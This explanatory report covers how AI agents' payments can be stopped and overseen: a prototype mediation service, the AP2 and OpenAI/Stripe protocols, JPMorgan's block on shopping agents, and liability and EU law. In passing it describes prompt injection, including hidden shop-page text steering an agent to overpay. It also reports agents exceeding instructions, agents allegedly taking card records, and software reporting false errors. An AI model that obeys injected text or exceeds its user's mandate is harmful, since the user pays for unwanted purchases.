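The researchers used five simple scripts in place of AI agents, each sending requests in a different way over eight cases. The scripts sent between eight and 24 requests each, but every script caused exactly eight payment attempts, four of which went through. Repeating a request or checking the stored status gave no new information. The outcome became available only when a script made the service query the provider again, and even then two of the eight cases stayed open because the provider never finished them.

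A further 96 cases had several workers using the same journal at once. The service resolved 78, left 18 pending and reported no conflicts. An earlier version had reported six false conflicts. One worker read that a payment was still waiting, a second recorded that it was complete, and the first then recorded its outdated answer. Both answers had been true when the provider gave them, but the service treated them as a contradiction and could never close the epoch. In the fixed version, each worker holds a lock while it reads from the provider and updates the journal. Where a lock isn't possible, a version number lets the service recognize an old answer.

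These are good results for a prototype, but the simulated provider always made at most one payment per identity and never revived a finished one. The evaluation therefore assumed that the provider's final answers are final. An earlier prototype made nine requests in Stripe's test mode and took 200 test cents, but the client program could read the service's key and journal, so it could have bypassed the service. It remains an assumption that a real provider would always report truthfully. The researchers also haven't proved that their Python program follows the model in every situation, though Lean checked six recorded runs of it, 64 steps in all.

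Hotel payments fit the model poorly because it does not include amounts and allows only one payment per identity. As Sharma explains, a hotel often places a hold at check-in and charges the card at check-out. Some Stripe accounts can take up to 50 partial payments from a single hold, followed by a final one. Others can charge more than the hold, generally by up to 15%, so a $200 hold could lead to a $230 charge. A business could therefore account for every payment identity and still be wrong about the total.

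### Four meanings of "stopped"

A company that tells a user "your agent's payments have stopped" could mean any of four things, which Nandi and colleagues distinguish:

- *Admission closed* means that the service accepts no new payments. The $200 may still leave.
- *Exposure covered* means that the business has reserved enough money for every payment that could still happen. It has set aside $200 without knowing whether it will need it.
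- *Execution stopped* means that no further payment can happen. The business may still not know whether it paid the hotel.
- *Exactly closed* means that no further payment can happen and the business knows about every payment that did.

Someone who presses a freeze button in a wallet probably wants the last of these, but a button that only blocks new payments gives them the first. The difference can cost money. If the user sees an error, assumes the hotel payment failed and books again by hand, the business may pay for two rooms. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, found cases in which the software showed an error for a change that had succeeded. It recommends that agents confirm a stop with a lasting change of state and show completed and cancelled actions separately.

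Covering the exposure also makes the money unavailable for anything else. In an example from *TrustBound*, a task has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget. When the business retires the allowance, the $300 stays reserved, since the agent may already have spent it or have a payment in progress. In Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), spending authority whose outcome is unknown likewise stays locked until there is authenticated evidence of settlement or proof that the payment can't happen. For a user with a small balance, this could feel much like a freeze of the money itself.

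### The privacy cost of complete mediation

The proof requires *complete mediation*, which means that every possible route for a payment in the epoch must pass through the service. These routes include every credential, every employee who can make a payment, and every crash-recovery procedure. Whoever runs the service can therefore refuse any of these payments, and the agent has no other way to pay. If the service breaks down, none of the payments can go through until it is restored.

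A travel business that runs its own service sees only its own agents spending its own money. If an AI platform or a wallet provider ran the service for a consumer, that company would control the only route for the consumer's agent payments and have a complete record of them.

The theorem requires only an identity for each payment and a truthful outcome, not a name, amount or purpose. A working service needs more information because it has to decide which payments to authorize. The service that Nandi and colleagues built reads the details from the seller's authenticated checkout. It rejects a $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim that the price is $1, which it couldn't do without seeing the price.

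Oswal (2026) points out in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* that such details tend to end up in a log that nobody can edit, since an editable log would be poor evidence. The most sensitive data then sits in the part of the system that is hardest to erase. Oswal proposes sorting the details of each action before they leave the user's own system. Some pass unchanged, while others are replaced by the answer needed to apply a rule, such as a yes or no on whether the recipient is on an approved list. A payment memo doesn't pass at all. The log also keeps a digest, a short code computed from the full details, so an auditor who later obtains those details can check that they match.

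Of the 19 kinds of detail Oswal sorted, 11 passed unchanged, six passed in reduced form and two did not pass. Oswal works on the system that uses this method, which so far runs only in a few private pilots. An early version left a patient's record number intact in a field that was supposed to hide it.

Removing names from a complete record doesn't make it anonymous. *WebPII* (2026) cites a 2015 study by de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four card transactions, each with only the shop and the date, could single out 90% of 1.1 million people. Reducing the recipient to a yes or no protects against this much better than deleting the customer's name. Leaving some payments out of the record would also protect the user, but the proof would then fail for the same reason as in the second counterexample.

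A user can also limit what the service learns by keeping the epoch small. If the hotel agent can pay only with a card that the business created for this trip, a complete record of that card reveals only that trip, but the guarantee also covers only that card. If separate companies ran the services for a user's hotels, groceries and subscriptions, no single company could see or halt all of the user's spending, and in an emergency the user would have to reach each one.

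## Google's and OpenAI's payment protocols: authority the user can withdraw

Most consumers will use agents on an AI platform such as ChatGPT or Gemini rather than run their own payment service, as the travel business does. The platform's software passes the user's permission on to sellers and payment companies. Two open protocols define what that permission contains: the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol of OpenAI and Stripe. Under both, permission can expire, or the AI platform can end it early. A user who changes their mind therefore depends on the platform to end the permission and tell anyone else who needs to know.

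### AP2's two mandates

AP2 divides the user's permission into two mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a *checkout mandate* proves to the seller that the agent may buy particular goods, and a *payment mandate* proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. (Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished basket at one price. An open mandate contains only conditions, such as a maximum price and acceptable products and sellers.

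If the user is present, they approve the final basket and sign the closed mandates. If they will be away, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandate specifies that key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the key.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets either the user or the company that provides the agent sign. The user can sign with a digital credential from a company that the seller trusts. Otherwise, the agent's provider shows the user the terms, obtains consent and signs with its own key, in which case the seller has only the provider's word that the user agreed.

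In both arrangements the user gives approval on a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model. Prompt injection, the kind of attack that emptied Grok's wallet, uses text that an agent reads to take control of what it does. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

### A purchase while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the purchase step by step:

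1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The agent finds a suitable product. The seller signs a statement of the basket and its price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's payment details, typically a wallet provider. The wallet provider checks the purchase against the user's conditions and issues a payment token.
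5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which checks the basket against the user's conditions.
6. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.

The wallet provider, the seller and the processor can each refuse a payment. They must check the user's conditions in ordinary code, and a condition that the code doesn't recognize counts as failed. A seller that cannot tell whether a basket meets the conditions can ask for the user to approve it personally. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping by agents, forbids a seller to complete a checkout without a mandate once the seller and the AI platform have agreed to use AP2 within it.

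The two mandates also limit what each party sees. The seller sees the basket and only the user's conditions that apply to it. If the user would also have accepted a different shoe from a different shop, the agent sends that alternative only as a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the text behind it. The approval screen can add decoy hashes so the seller can't count the alternatives. The wallet provider and the card network see the seller, the amount and the card, but not the goods. The payment mandate contains a hash of the basket, so someone who holds both mandates can show in a dispute that they belong together.

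This separation weakens when one company plays several roles, which AP2 allows, or when companies share mandates under private agreements. A seller that processes its own payments could read in the payment mandate that the user was willing to pay $150 for shoes it had priced at $140. It could not raise the price of that basket, which it has already signed, but it could keep the figure and use it to price the user's next purchase. The AI platform sees both mandates in any case, because its agent drafts them.

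### How a mandate ends

AP2's designers advise developers to give an open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task. In their example, a mandate to buy a limited-edition sneaker for up to $200 expires after one hour. The expiry time is recommended but not required.

AP2's documentation recommends that AI platforms let users manage their active mandates, and describes notifications and time limits as important for keeping users in control. But AP2 defines no message for telling a seller, wallet provider or processor that a mandate is no longer valid. None of its four general error codes means "withdrawn", and none of its required checks includes finding out whether the user has withdrawn permission. A user can therefore ask the agent to discard an open mandate, but AP2 provides no way to tell the other parties to stop accepting it.

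Developers could add a validity check to AP2, because its credential format has an optional field for looking up whether a credential is still valid, and AP2 permits any field of that format. *Categorical Mandate Cancellation Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposes a standard record of who cancelled a mandate, why, and from what date. The record would distinguish between user requests, seller requests, terminations for compliance reasons and ordinary expiry. It would be useful evidence, but it would not block a payment by itself.

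AP2 may still change. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry association known for its work on secure sign-in. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and OpenAI co-chairs a related group on how users delegate actions to agents.

### The shared payment token

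The Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent much less discretion. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user has chosen to buy, and sends them to the seller's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the seller, who uses it to collect the money.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires every token to name one seller, one checkout session, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. For now, each token can be used only once.

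Stripe's shared payment token was the first to work with the protocol. The token refers to a card stored in the Stripe account of the company that runs the agent, and that company sets the limits. A sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows up to $10 within 24 hours. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, "the agent", meaning the company with the Stripe account, can revoke a token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it. Stripe notifies both sides. The user can't revoke the token through Stripe and must ask the AI platform to do it.

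This revocation is a feature of Stripe's token, not of the protocol. The protocol's payment page lists an operation for creating a token but none for cancelling one, so a platform that uses another processor might have to wait for the token to expire. According to OpenAI's *Checkout API reference*, sellers with the card industry's highest security certification can also opt to receive the full card number and security code along with the limits, which then hold only if the seller's systems enforce them.

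A seller who gets a Stripe token doesn't see the card number. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, the token does include a billing name, the card's brand, country and last four digits, and a "fingerprint" that lets the seller recognize the same card again. The seller can therefore link the user's purchases at its shop. Stripe may also add risk scores, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using the card, though bot use seems an odd reason to block a payment that an agent is supposed to make.

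### OpenAI's checkout since 2025

OpenAI launched its first checkout, Instant Checkout, in fall 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through it. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reported that Instant Checkout users bought roughly a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site.

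On November 13, 2026, OpenAI started again with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The agent pays with a card token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Before every purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and passes a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

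OpenAI also has a token-based payment sheet inside ChatGPT, but only for selected marketplaces. Its developer documentation recommends sending buyers to the seller's own website instead.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the user can stop a purchase by not approving it. Sellers can stop one too, and Pogorelec (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that their fraud filters may block legitimate purchases. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele. Users can't refuse approval if an agent may buy without asking, so they need a way to withdraw permission they have already given.

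### Running shoes by Thursday night

Suppose that on Monday a user allows an agent to spend up to $150 on running shoes before Friday.

Under AP2, "running shoes" has to be written as a list of products, because the standard condition on goods compares product identifiers. The open checkout mandate might list four models and two shops. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of 15,000 cents and allows no payment after midnight on Thursday. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet provider that followed the example would read 15,000 as $15,000 instead of $150.

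On Thursday morning the user decides to keep the old shoes and cancels in the app. If the agent is still looking, the platform can delete the mandates and block the agent's key from signing. The shops and the wallet provider haven't seen the mandates yet, so nobody else needs to know. Ordinary code has to do this, rather than the agent, because if the user only types "never mind" and the agent misunderstands, the mandates stay valid until midnight and a $140 pair would pass every check.

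If the agent instead found the shoes an hour earlier and received a token from the wallet provider, deleting the mandates does not recall that token. In the terms of *TrustBound*, the platform has closed the fence, but a right is still outstanding. AP2 allows wallet providers, card networks and processors to invalidate tokens, which it mentions as a defense against agents that use the same mandate twice, but it doesn't define how the platform would ask them to do so. A platform that runs its own wallet can cancel the token internally. Otherwise, the seller and its processor may never learn that the mandates were deleted, in which case the seller charges $140 in good faith.

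The Agentic Commerce Protocol has no token for Monday's instruction, because a token requires a checkout session at a particular shop. The agent would offer the $140 pair on Thursday, and the user would decline. If the user clicks the buy button at 9:00 and regrets it at 9:05, the platform can revoke the Stripe token. Stripe will then refuse any new payment with it, and the seller will get a notice. But the seller normally charges as part of completing the order, so a revocation at 9:05 would probably come too late to stop the payment.

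| Time of the withdrawal | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol with Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still looking | The platform deletes the mandates, and nobody else has seen them | No token exists yet |
| The seller could charge but hasn't | The platform must arrange a cancellation with the wallet provider itself | The platform revokes the token, and Stripe blocks the charge and notifies the seller |
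| The seller has charged | Only a refund or a dispute can return the money | Only a refund or a dispute can return the money |

If the charge goes through, the shop may well agree to cancel the order. If the shop refuses, the user's position in a dispute is weaker than it would be without the protocol. The mandates and receipts would show that the user allowed this shoe at this price on this day, but not the user's cancellation. The user would need separate proof of that, such as a timestamped message from the platform.

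Under US rules for debit cards, when a consumer has given someone else the card, that person's payments count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, an agent's payments might still count as authorized after the user cancels with the platform but not the bank. A user who doubts that the cancellation worked could have the bank freeze the whole card.

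### What the AI platform can halt and read

An AI platform can stop one shopping task by ending the session, deleting the mandates or revoking the token. It can also suspend the user's whole account. OpenAI's terms of use allow this when a user breaks its rules, when the law requires it, or when the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. These grounds are much wider than the conditions in a mandate, and they can apply even when nothing is wrong with the purchase.

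A suspended user keeps the money and can use the card elsewhere, but can no longer use ChatGPT for payments or anything else. To get the account back, the user has to appeal to OpenAI, the company that suspended it. The suspension could also lock the user out of the page for managing mandates. The platform would then have to cancel the mandates itself, which AP2 doesn't require it to do.

The platform can also switch off the feature for everyone. OpenAI did this to Instant Checkout, and Walmart's experience suggests the reason was commercial. Shutting off the feature would also be useful if attackers found a way to manipulate many agents at once, but it would stop safe purchases too, and an individual user would have no decision to appeal.

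None of these stops requires much information. To delete a mandate or revoke a token, the platform only needs to know which one. But it can read far more. OpenAI's privacy policy covers what users type and upload, their payment information and their transaction history, and allows the company to use personal data to prevent fraud and misuse. OpenAI's documentation for the ChatGPT payment sheet shows a checkout record with the buyer's name, address and phone number, every item and the total. ChatGPT adds an identifier for the conversation, so an order can be traced to the messages that led to it.

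These records would help the platform decide when a stop is justified. Suppose a shop's web page contains hidden instructions for the agent to buy the most expensive running shoes on the user's list. The bank sees a $149 payment to a permitted shop, while the platform could see the hidden instructions and the user's request for something cheap. But to look for such attacks, software or sometimes employees must examine private conversations, and a request for running shoes may include details of an injury or a diagnosis.

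### What a signed mandate leaves out

A seller or bank has good reason to refuse a payment if the signature is false, the mandate has expired or the price exceeds the limit. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud teams, dispute processes and regulators need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Banks have asked for the same kind of evidence, and the lack of it is part of the dispute over JPMorgan's block on shopping agents. A valid pair of mandates provides most of this evidence, and zero-knowledge proofs might one day let a bank check that a payment is within the user's limits without seeing what they are.

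A bank would need to know more to justify a freeze. On Thursday the shoe purchase satisfies every condition even though the user no longer wants it, and it would also do so if the hidden text had chosen the shoe. AP2's designers accept this. They intend the limits to contain the damage from a manipulated agent, which can still make a bad purchase within them. A seller sees only its own checkout, so it can't tell whether the agent is buying the same shoes elsewhere. The wallet provider is better placed to notice a problem when a mandate allows repeated purchases up to a total budget, because an agent that uses up a year's budget in an afternoon would stand out.

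AP2 also lets the approval screen attach "risk data" to a payment mandate, without defining what that data may include. The data could help a bank spot fraud, but it could also give the bank some of the personal details that the two mandates were designed to keep separate.

Letting users change their minds, though, requires no extra personal data. The wallet provider and the processor only need to know whether the mandate is still valid. They would have to check just before issuing the token and again before charging, since the user may withdraw the mandate at any time. Whoever answers these queries could learn where the user shops, but the platform could avoid this by publishing a coded list of withdrawn mandates for the companies to download in full. Effective withdrawal therefore seems possible with little loss of privacy.

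### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for a stop function. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing the system can intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a payment, pausing the agent would presumably not be enough to reach a safe state, since a seller might still hold a token.

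An ordinary shopping agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. That category covers safety-related parts of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, policing and assessing people's creditworthiness but not shopping. An agent that also decided whether to lend the user $150 might qualify. A bank's software for refusing suspicious agents generally would not, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit category.

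Even if the article applied, it might not give the shopper a stop button. It concerns the people an organization assigns to oversee an AI system it uses, and the Act doesn't count someone using AI for personal purposes as such an organization. An AI platform could comply by giving the button to its own staff.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, holds that users should be able to override an agent's actions. This principle has no legal force, but it covers the running shoes purchase, which the AI Act probably doesn't. ChatGPT Wallet satisfies it up to the moment of approval. For AP2 to satisfy it, platforms would have to offer the page for managing mandates, which is now optional, and wallet providers would have to check for withdrawals before issuing a token.

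## JPMorgan's block on shopping agents: the bank's power to refuse

An agent with a valid mandate can still fail to pay, because the bank that issued the user's card can decline any charge. JPMorgan Chase uses that power to block AI agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when the customer has given the agent the card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report of November 13. The rule affects many people, since JPMorgan is the largest credit card issuer by purchase volume, according to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*.

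### What the bank refuses

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a humidifier for less than $90 and gives it the number of a Chase card. The agent finds one for $84 and enters the number at the shop's checkout, but JPMorgan declines the charge. The card still works, so the user can still buy the humidifier directly. Each refusal stops only one payment, but a bank that refuses every time has in effect barred the agent from using the card.

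Telling JPMorgan that the purchase was genuine may not help, because the bank objects to how the agent got the card details. The user could give the agent a card from another bank. PYMNTS reported that agents were already paying with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

Stripe offers another way to get past JPMorgan's block, a single-use virtual card. Sellers complain that these count as commercial cards, which cost more to accept. JPMorgan may also learn less about the purchase, because if the user funds the virtual card with a Chase card, the bank might see a payment to Stripe instead of one to the shop.

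The rule is hard to enforce because a card number typed by an agent produces much the same charge as one typed by a person. The bank needs other clues, such as the internet address and browser details that a shop passes on during an online identity check. An address in a data center would suggest an agent, but an agent working inside the user's own browser could look just like the user. Shrivastav (2026), in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, describes banks as also struggling to tell people from agents when someone logs in to their own websites, and to find out whether the customer consented.

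### The bank's reasons and the response

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had explained a related block in October, on outside agents that log in to customer accounts. He called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). A spokesperson said the bank turns away agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's permission. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) found that several large banks adopted the same limit within a week, letting outside agents look at accounts but not move money on their own.

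These reasons apply less strongly to cards. Someone who misuses a login might empty an account, whereas a credit card number only allows charges, which the customer can dispute. The card block fits better with a September warning from a group of global banks, which argued that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

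Meta declined to tell Hong whether its personal agent, Muse, could still help people with their finances if more banks blocked agents. It pointed to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the customer-service company Sierra for how agents identify themselves and get customers' permission. In a survey by PYMNTS, 52% of consumers wanted to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase. This suggests that many customers would dislike having a bank narrow their options, though the question wasn't about JPMorgan.

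JPMorgan doesn't seem to want to block agents from its cards permanently. By December 7 it was in talks with leading technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026).

### A separate credential for each agent

Visa and Mastercard offer an alternative to handing over the card number. Their programs, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, give the agent a token of its own:

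1. The user adds a card on an AI platform, and the platform asks the card network for a token.
2. The network consults the card-issuing bank, which can check that the request really comes from its customer, for instance with a code sent to the customer's phone.
3. The network issues a token for use by that platform's agent.
4. When the agent buys something, the charge reaches the bank under that token, so the bank knows that an agent is paying and which platform runs it.

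Phone wallets already work in a similar way. If a customer loses a phone, the bank can suspend the phone's token while the plastic card keeps working. It can likewise suspend an agent's token if the agent starts buying things the customer didn't want. If the agent has the real card number, the bank has to either try to recognize the agent's purchases and decline them one by one, or cancel the card, which forces the customer to update the number with every company that charges it.

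Tokens also limit the damage from theft. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly took more than 600,000 credit card records from two organizations. A thief can try a stolen card number at any online shop, but a stolen token restricted to one platform should fail anywhere else.

The bank also gains the much broader power to stop one agent for all its customers at once, as an AI platform can by switching off its checkout. This would block safe purchases too. The IMF note by Davidovic and Tourpe lists correlated behavior among the risks of agents in payments, and many copies of one agent making the same mistake would be an example.

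### Visa's conditions for agent platforms

A token identifies the platform but doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase. Visa therefore sets four conditions for companies that let users place orders through agents, as Goodwin summarizes them. The platform must:

- register with the network
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce controls on transactions that match what the user delegated
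- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

For the humidifier, the platform would confirm that the instruction came from the user, set a $90 limit and record both. If a manipulated agent tried to buy a $300 model, the platform's controls should block the purchase before the charge reached the bank.

These conditions leave the platform checking its own agent. If the platform misread the instruction and recorded a limit of $190, its controls would enforce the wrong figure. Goodwin points out that following the network's rules probably protects a platform from the network's fines, but customers can still bring claims that it breached the contract or exceeded the authority they gave it.

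Registration may also exclude people who run a shopping agent themselves, the way Nik Pash ran Lobstar Wilde, because they may have no company to register the agent.

### What the bank can't see

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the user authorized. Speakers discussed this problem in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

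Suppose the user's full request was for a humidifier under $90, delivered by Saturday, because the user's father is coming home from the hospital with pneumonia. The agent buys the $84 model, which arrives the following Tuesday. The bank sees $84 paid to a shop for household goods and has no reason to object. It could catch more mistakes like this if it knew more about the request, but the user would have to give up some privacy.

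| What the bank receives | What it could do | What it would learn about the user |
|---|---|---|
| The charge | Decline an unusual amount or seller | Where and when the user shops, and for how much |
| The limit, permitted sellers and expiry date | Decline a $140 humidifier | How much the user was prepared to spend, and where |
| The product and delivery deadline as well | Decline the late delivery, or help settle a complaint about it | What the user buys and how urgently |
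| The whole conversation | Judge what an ambiguous request meant | The father's illness, and anything else the user mentioned |

A bank that knew the customer's spending limit could stop a large overspend, and the limit reveals only a little more than the charge does. Seeing the customer's conversation with the agent would help mainly in disputes over ambiguous requests. Michael Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at J.P. Morgan Payments, gave Tearsheet the example of an agent told to "reorder office supplies". If an item is out of stock, the agent may put availability ahead of cost. The payment wouldn't show whether the customer would have agreed to that, and the conversation might not either.

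JPMorgan is interested in this kind of evidence. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, the bank said that knowing who or what authorized a purchase is becoming as important as knowing how it was paid for. But a bank that also sets credit limits could find other uses for a customer's conversations. The father in the example also never agreed to share his diagnosis with his child's bank.

As a compromise, the AI platform could keep the conversation and send the bank the spending limit and a hash of the full instruction before each purchase. As with Oswal's logs, the bank would see the original instruction only if there were a dispute, and would then check it against the hash. The bank would never see the requests of users who don't dispute a purchase, who are presumably the majority. But the hash couldn't show whether the platform had recorded the instruction correctly, and the platform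 may be the party at fault.

Information can also leak from the bank to the platform. The Clearing House panel noted that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. An agent that logs in to pay for an $84 humidifier might also read the user's salary, rent and medical bills. A card token lets the agent pay without seeing any of this. JPMorgan's block on logins protects privacy here, even if the bank has other motives.

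### Who pays for an agent's mistake

US law caps what customers lose to unauthorized payments. The limit is $50 for credit cards. For debit cards, it is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and $500 after that. A customer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement to report the problem can lose more.

These caps may not help when an agent exceeds its user's instructions. If the law treats an agent like a person to whom the user has lent the card, a user whose agent bought two humidifiers instead of one could not claim that the payment was unauthorized. The user could still make that claim if a thief stole the card number from the agent and used it, because the user never gave the thief the card.

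Several banks have tried to settle the question in their customer agreements. Since November 24, Wells Fargo's agreement has treated an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer "without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Citi goes further and holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026). That term might not survive a challenge, because the federal law on electronic transfers doesn't let consumers sign away the rights it gives them, including protection against theft. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

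At The Clearing House's conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The loss would then fall on the company best able to prevent the mistake, since neither the customer nor the bank can fix the agent. This rule wouldn't settle cases like Lozanoff's, in which the two sides disagree about what the instruction meant.

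American Express pledged in April to pay for some mistakes made by AI agents, according to Kubinec's *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026). The pledge covers charges that result from an agent's error if the agent is registered and the cardholder has authorized it, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*. To decide whether the agent made an error, the company presumably needs some evidence of what the cardholder asked for. Any company that pays for agents' mistakes therefore has a reason to look at users' instructions, so generous protection may reduce users' privacy.

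The customer's legal protection also depends on the type of card. If the humidifier never arrives, federal law lets a credit card customer dispute the charge as a billing error. The corresponding law for debit cards doesn't list undelivered goods as an error, so a debit card customer has to rely on the card network's rules or the bank's goodwill.

### When a bank may block under European law

US federal law has no general list of permitted reasons for declining a card purchase, but the European Union restricts when a bank may block a card. Under Article 68 of the second Payment Services Directive, the bank's contract with the customer must give it the right to block the card, and the bank must have an objectively justified reason related to the security of the card, suspected unauthorized or fraudulent use or, for cards with a credit line, a significantly higher risk that the customer can't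 repay.

The bank must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterward. It may stay silent only if an explanation would compromise security or break another law. When the reasons no longer exist, it must unblock the card or replace it.

A bank that froze a card because someone had hijacked the user's agent would easily meet this test. A permanent ban on all agents would be harder to defend, since many agent purchases show no sign of fraud. The bank might reply that giving software a card number is insecure in itself, but that argument would be weaker if the agent used a registered token instead.

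A rule like JPMorgan's, which declines purchases but leaves the card working, would probably fall under Article 79 of the directive instead. That article forbids a bank to refuse an authorized payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless another law prohibits the payment. When a bank refuses a payment, it must normally notify the customer, give the reasons if possible and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. A European bank could try to add a ban on agents to its contracts, but it would have to tell customers two months in advance. Banks may seldom have to decide whether to refuse an agent's payment, because online card payments in the EU usually require a second proof of identity, such as approval in the bank's app, which an agent with only a card number often couldn't provide.

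The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in 2023 to replace these parts of the directive. The proposal keeps the grounds for blocking, the duty to notify and the duty to unblock almost unchanged, and adds that a bank may not raise an agreed spending limit on its own. It also requires banks to monitor payments for fraud, using data such as past transactions, the customer's typical behavior and the device's internet address. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025 that makes banks liable for more kinds of fraud. This added liability would give banks a stronger motive to watch agents closely and block the ones they don't recognize.

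### Do the blocks protect customers or shut out rivals?

The case for protection rests partly on what banks have found in their own systems. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that unvetted agents were getting into accounts at US banks. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. Even without these reports, a bank can reasonably distrust software that signs in with a customer's password.

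But the banks also have commercial reasons. In July 2025, JPMorgan told data aggregators, which connect banks with financial apps, to expect fees of hundreds of millions of dollars for access to customer data, as Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) reported. The bank could point to real costs. An employee complained in an internal memo, quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025), that aggregators requested data several times a day even when customers weren't using the apps. The column argues that JPMorgan's later deal with Plaid, one of the largest aggregators, entrenched both companies.

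Agents could also draw deposits away from banks. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK. Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, reports that Stripe leads in agent payments, which worries the card companies. JPMorgan is working with the software company Mirakl on a service that lets merchants sell through agents. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, predicted that big banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and then sell access. By late October, he wrote, they had done the first two and were negotiating the third.

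JPMorgan's December talks fit this prediction, but they are also consistent with the bank wanting a safer way for agents to pay. The accusation of exclusion is weaker for cards than for bank accounts, because a Chase customer can give an agent a Citi card in a minute, and JPMorgan then loses the transaction. Moving a bank account takes much longer, and Beliūnas counted six large firms that had restricted outside agents' access since mid-October.

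The new liability terms are hard to explain as customer protection, because a customer whose agent is hacked would be worse off under them. A bank that worried mainly about its customers could do more of what Scalable Capital does. The German company lets AI models analyze customers' portfolios and place trades, but customers have to approve the trades, and the models can't make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong.

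JPMorgan's terms for agent companies will be better evidence of its motives than the block itself. The block will look like a security measure if any developer that meets published safety conditions can register at a price that reflects the bank's costs. If only a few large companies can negotiate access, smaller developers with equally safe agents will have good reason to call the block a barrier to competition.

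## Agent wallets and x402: the wallet provider's freeze

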